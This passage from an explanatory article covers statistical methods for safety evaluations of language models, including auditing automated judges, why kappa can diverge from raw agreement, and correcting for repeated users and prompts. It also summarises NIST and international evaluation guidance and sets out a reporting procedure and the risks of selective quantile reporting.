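Checking only those answers won't find harmful answers that the judge missed. Suppose people also check 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passed answers could still be harmful. That is almost 300 answers, three times as many as the judge found. Checking more of the answers that scored just below the threshold may reveal misses faster, but the evaluator then needs to correct the estimated miss rate for the non-random selection.

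Broadwater and Broadwater tested their AIR-Bench judge on 200 answers that one of them had graded without seeing the judge's labels. The judge and the human agreed on 80% of the answers. About 81% of the judge's flags were correct, and the judge caught 76% of the failures.

These error rates may not apply to the full test because the sample was far from typical. The judge had flagged 45% of its 200 answers, compared with 7.5% of Qwen's answers and 0.6% of Gemma's in the main experiments. Of the 110 answers the judge passed, the human considered 23 to be failures. If the same share of Qwen's passed answers were failures, its true failure rate would be about 25%. The real rate may be much lower, but confirming that would require checking a random sample of passed answers.

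### Two judges with 98.85% agreement and a kappa of 0.387

In their smaller StrongREJECT experiment, Broadwater and Broadwater graded 7,825 answers from Qwen in two ways. One judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The other used the benchmark's own rubric, which scores how convincing and specific an answer is, and counted any score above zero as unsafe. The two agreed on 98.85% of the answers when Qwen had a safety prompt. The published totals imply these counts:

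| | Rubric: unsafe | Rubric: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge: unsafe | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Safety judge: safe | 73 | 7,706 | 7,779 |
| Total | 102 | 7,723 | 7,825 |

Almost all the agreement is on answers that both judges rated safe. Of the 119 answers that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 29. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the safety judge even more often, on 99.4% of all answers.

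Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>*o*</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>*e*</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge flagged the same number of answers as it actually did, but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is 98.12%, and the judges achieved only 0.73 of the remaining 1.88 percentage points, which gives a kappa of 0.387.

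Without the safety prompt, unsafe answers were more common and agreement was lower, at 95.82%, but kappa was higher, at 0.634.

Kappa can be low even when judges are accurate, if harmful answers are rare. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 0.5% of safe ones, with independent errors. If 10% of answers are harmful, the judges agree on 97.3% of answers and kappa is 0.84. If only 0.1% are harmful, they agree on 99.0% but kappa falls to 0.14. The counts in the table are more informative than the agreement rate or kappa.

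The comparison also can't show which judge was right. Some disagreements may come from the judges' different definitions of failure. Both judges ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

### Repeated users and prompts

Conversations from the same user tend to be alike, so ten from one person contain less information than one from each of ten people. Suppose every user has *m* conversations, and the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same user is *ρ*. The variance of an average is then larger than for independent conversations by a factor of

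$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 users, ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 10,000 conversations are only as informative as about 2,700 independent ones.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses logs from 15 deployed models to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that a user sends another message. It compares conversations in which a model refused with similar ones in which it didn't. In one set of 29,936 conversations between GPT-3.5-turbo and 10,130 users, identified by their IP addresses, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue.

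| Conversations treated as related | 95% confidence interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | +6.0 to +10.3 |
| Those with nearly identical prompts | +0.3 to +16.0 |
| Those from the same user | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Accounting for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, which turned an apparently clear effect into an inconclusive one. The variance rose by a factor of about 43, so the 29,936 conversations were only as informative as about 700 independent ones. If every user had had exactly three conversations, which was the average, the variance could at most have tripled, so a small number of very active users must have had a large influence on the result.

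Kireyev also found that 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal in this set repeated the request or pushed harder for an answer. When the comparison used only pairs of conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, so repeated users probably affected the estimate as well as its uncertainty.

The correction matters much less when few users dominate. For GPT-4o on similar conversations, the interval widened only from [−4.1, −1.7] to [−4.4, −1.5]. Kireyev found ten of the 13 main results statistically significant when treating conversations as independent, and seven when accounting for related ones.

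In a safety test, a cluster can also be a group of rewordings of one request, prompts from the same template, or answers to one prompt. A bootstrap should resample whole clusters instead of single answers. For example, if a test has 25 rewordings of each of 300 requests, the bootstrap should resample the 300 requests.

### What current guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed variation between prompts in two documents in early 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. With *n* prompts and *k* answers to each, the variances of the measured rate are

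$$\text{these prompts: }\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}\qquad\text{similar prompts: }\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}$$

Taking more answers per prompt reduces only the part they have in common. The table applies the formulas to Example 1, with 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2%.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Standard error, these prompts | Standard error, similar prompts |
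|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2% chance on every prompt | 1 | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| A | 50 | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
| B, always fails on 20 prompts | 1 | 0 | 0.44 points |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.44 points |

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions. Intervals based on the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, are too wide for the benchmark itself but valid for similar questions.

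The publication recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can estimate a separate difficulty for each question. In tests of 22 language models, these regressions gave narrower intervals. They also showed how two tasks with average scores of about 83% differed. Compared with their results on logic questions, the language models' results on word problems about tables were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions.

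Mixed models need more assumptions, usually including that the prompts' effects follow a normal distribution. That assumption may not fit a safety test in which most prompts never produce a failure and a few always do. The three benchmarks in the study measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't show how well the method works for rare failures.

The other NIST document, on running automated benchmarks, is a draft. NIST announced it in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. A group of Princeton University researchers noted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft identifies two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of test items. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item, and describes measuring worst-case behaviour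 as an emerging practice.

The researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend reporting each task's variance across runs, the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity. They had run each task five times in a study of 14 leading models. They also warned that grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service test, the models' ability to predict their own failures looked better in almost every case.

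Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union published joint advice in July through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several trials per item, a measure of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and advises evaluators to keep full logs and check automated judges against human judges on a representative sample.

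That last recommendation needs adapting for rare failures. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, a representative sample of 200 will usually contain none, so it can't show how many harmful answers the judge misses. The document mostly covers capability tests, and excludes tests of refusal and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't specify which worst-case statistics to use or how much data they need. So there is still little official guidance on the tail of a safety evaluation.

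### A reporting procedure

An evaluator could report a safety test in this order:

1. **State the population of prompts and users.** Explain where the prompts came from, which users they represent and how common each type of request is. Say whether the results describe only these prompts or similar ones too.
2. **Sample repeatedly.** Collect several answers to each prompt and record which prompt and user each answer belongs to. A small pilot can show how much answers vary and how many to collect.
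3. **Show the distribution.** Give the failure rate at every severity threshold, and the number of prompts that failed never, sometimes and always. Include the number of answers behind each figure.
4. **Use thresholds and groups fixed beforehand.** Publish the choice of thresholds, tail sizes and groups before running the test, and label any later comparison as exploratory. If the evaluator needs data to choose a threshold, those prompts shouldn't count towards the final results.
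5. **Give tail measures with intervals.** State how many independent prompts or users are in the tail, and resample whole clusters to calculate the intervals. Correct for the number of groups tested.
6. **Recheck flagged cases by hand.** Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. They should also check a random sample of passed answers, and the evaluator should recalculate the results if the labels change.

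### When a plain rate is the better choice

The full procedure can cost far more than estimating a single failure rate, and the repeated answers may be a waste for a developer who wants only the expected number of failures. Suppose the budget allows 10,000 answers and failures follow model B's pattern. Sending 10,000 different prompts once each estimates the failure rate on similar prompts with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, while sending 1,000 prompts ten times each gives a standard error of 0.44 points. New prompts are therefore a better use of the budget for estimating a plain rate, provided they are cheap to write.

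A plain rate is also the better choice for a quick check of many versions of a model during training, or when the test is small. In a test of 200 prompts, the worst 1% is only two prompts, so a failure rate with an interval, plus the text of every failed answer, will be more useful than a CVaR. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and what evaluators with small budgets should prioritise.

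### Selective reporting of quantiles

Tail measures give a developer many more numbers to choose from. In the safety-training experiment by Entesari and Fazlyab, harm scores fell at the median but rose at the 0.95 quantile, so someone promoting the training could quote the first result and a critic could quote the second. Even if two models were identical, chance would make each look better at some quantiles.

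Readers can judge such choices better if they know when researchers made them. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that their records don't show whether they chose their main method for ranking prompts before seeing the results, so they treat comparisons between versions of the method as exploratory.

A hand-picked quantile can mislead even more than a mean. In Example 2, model B's developer could truthfully report a 0.95 quantile of 0, compared with 1 for model A. That figure would hide all of B's severe answers, whereas the mean at least includes them.
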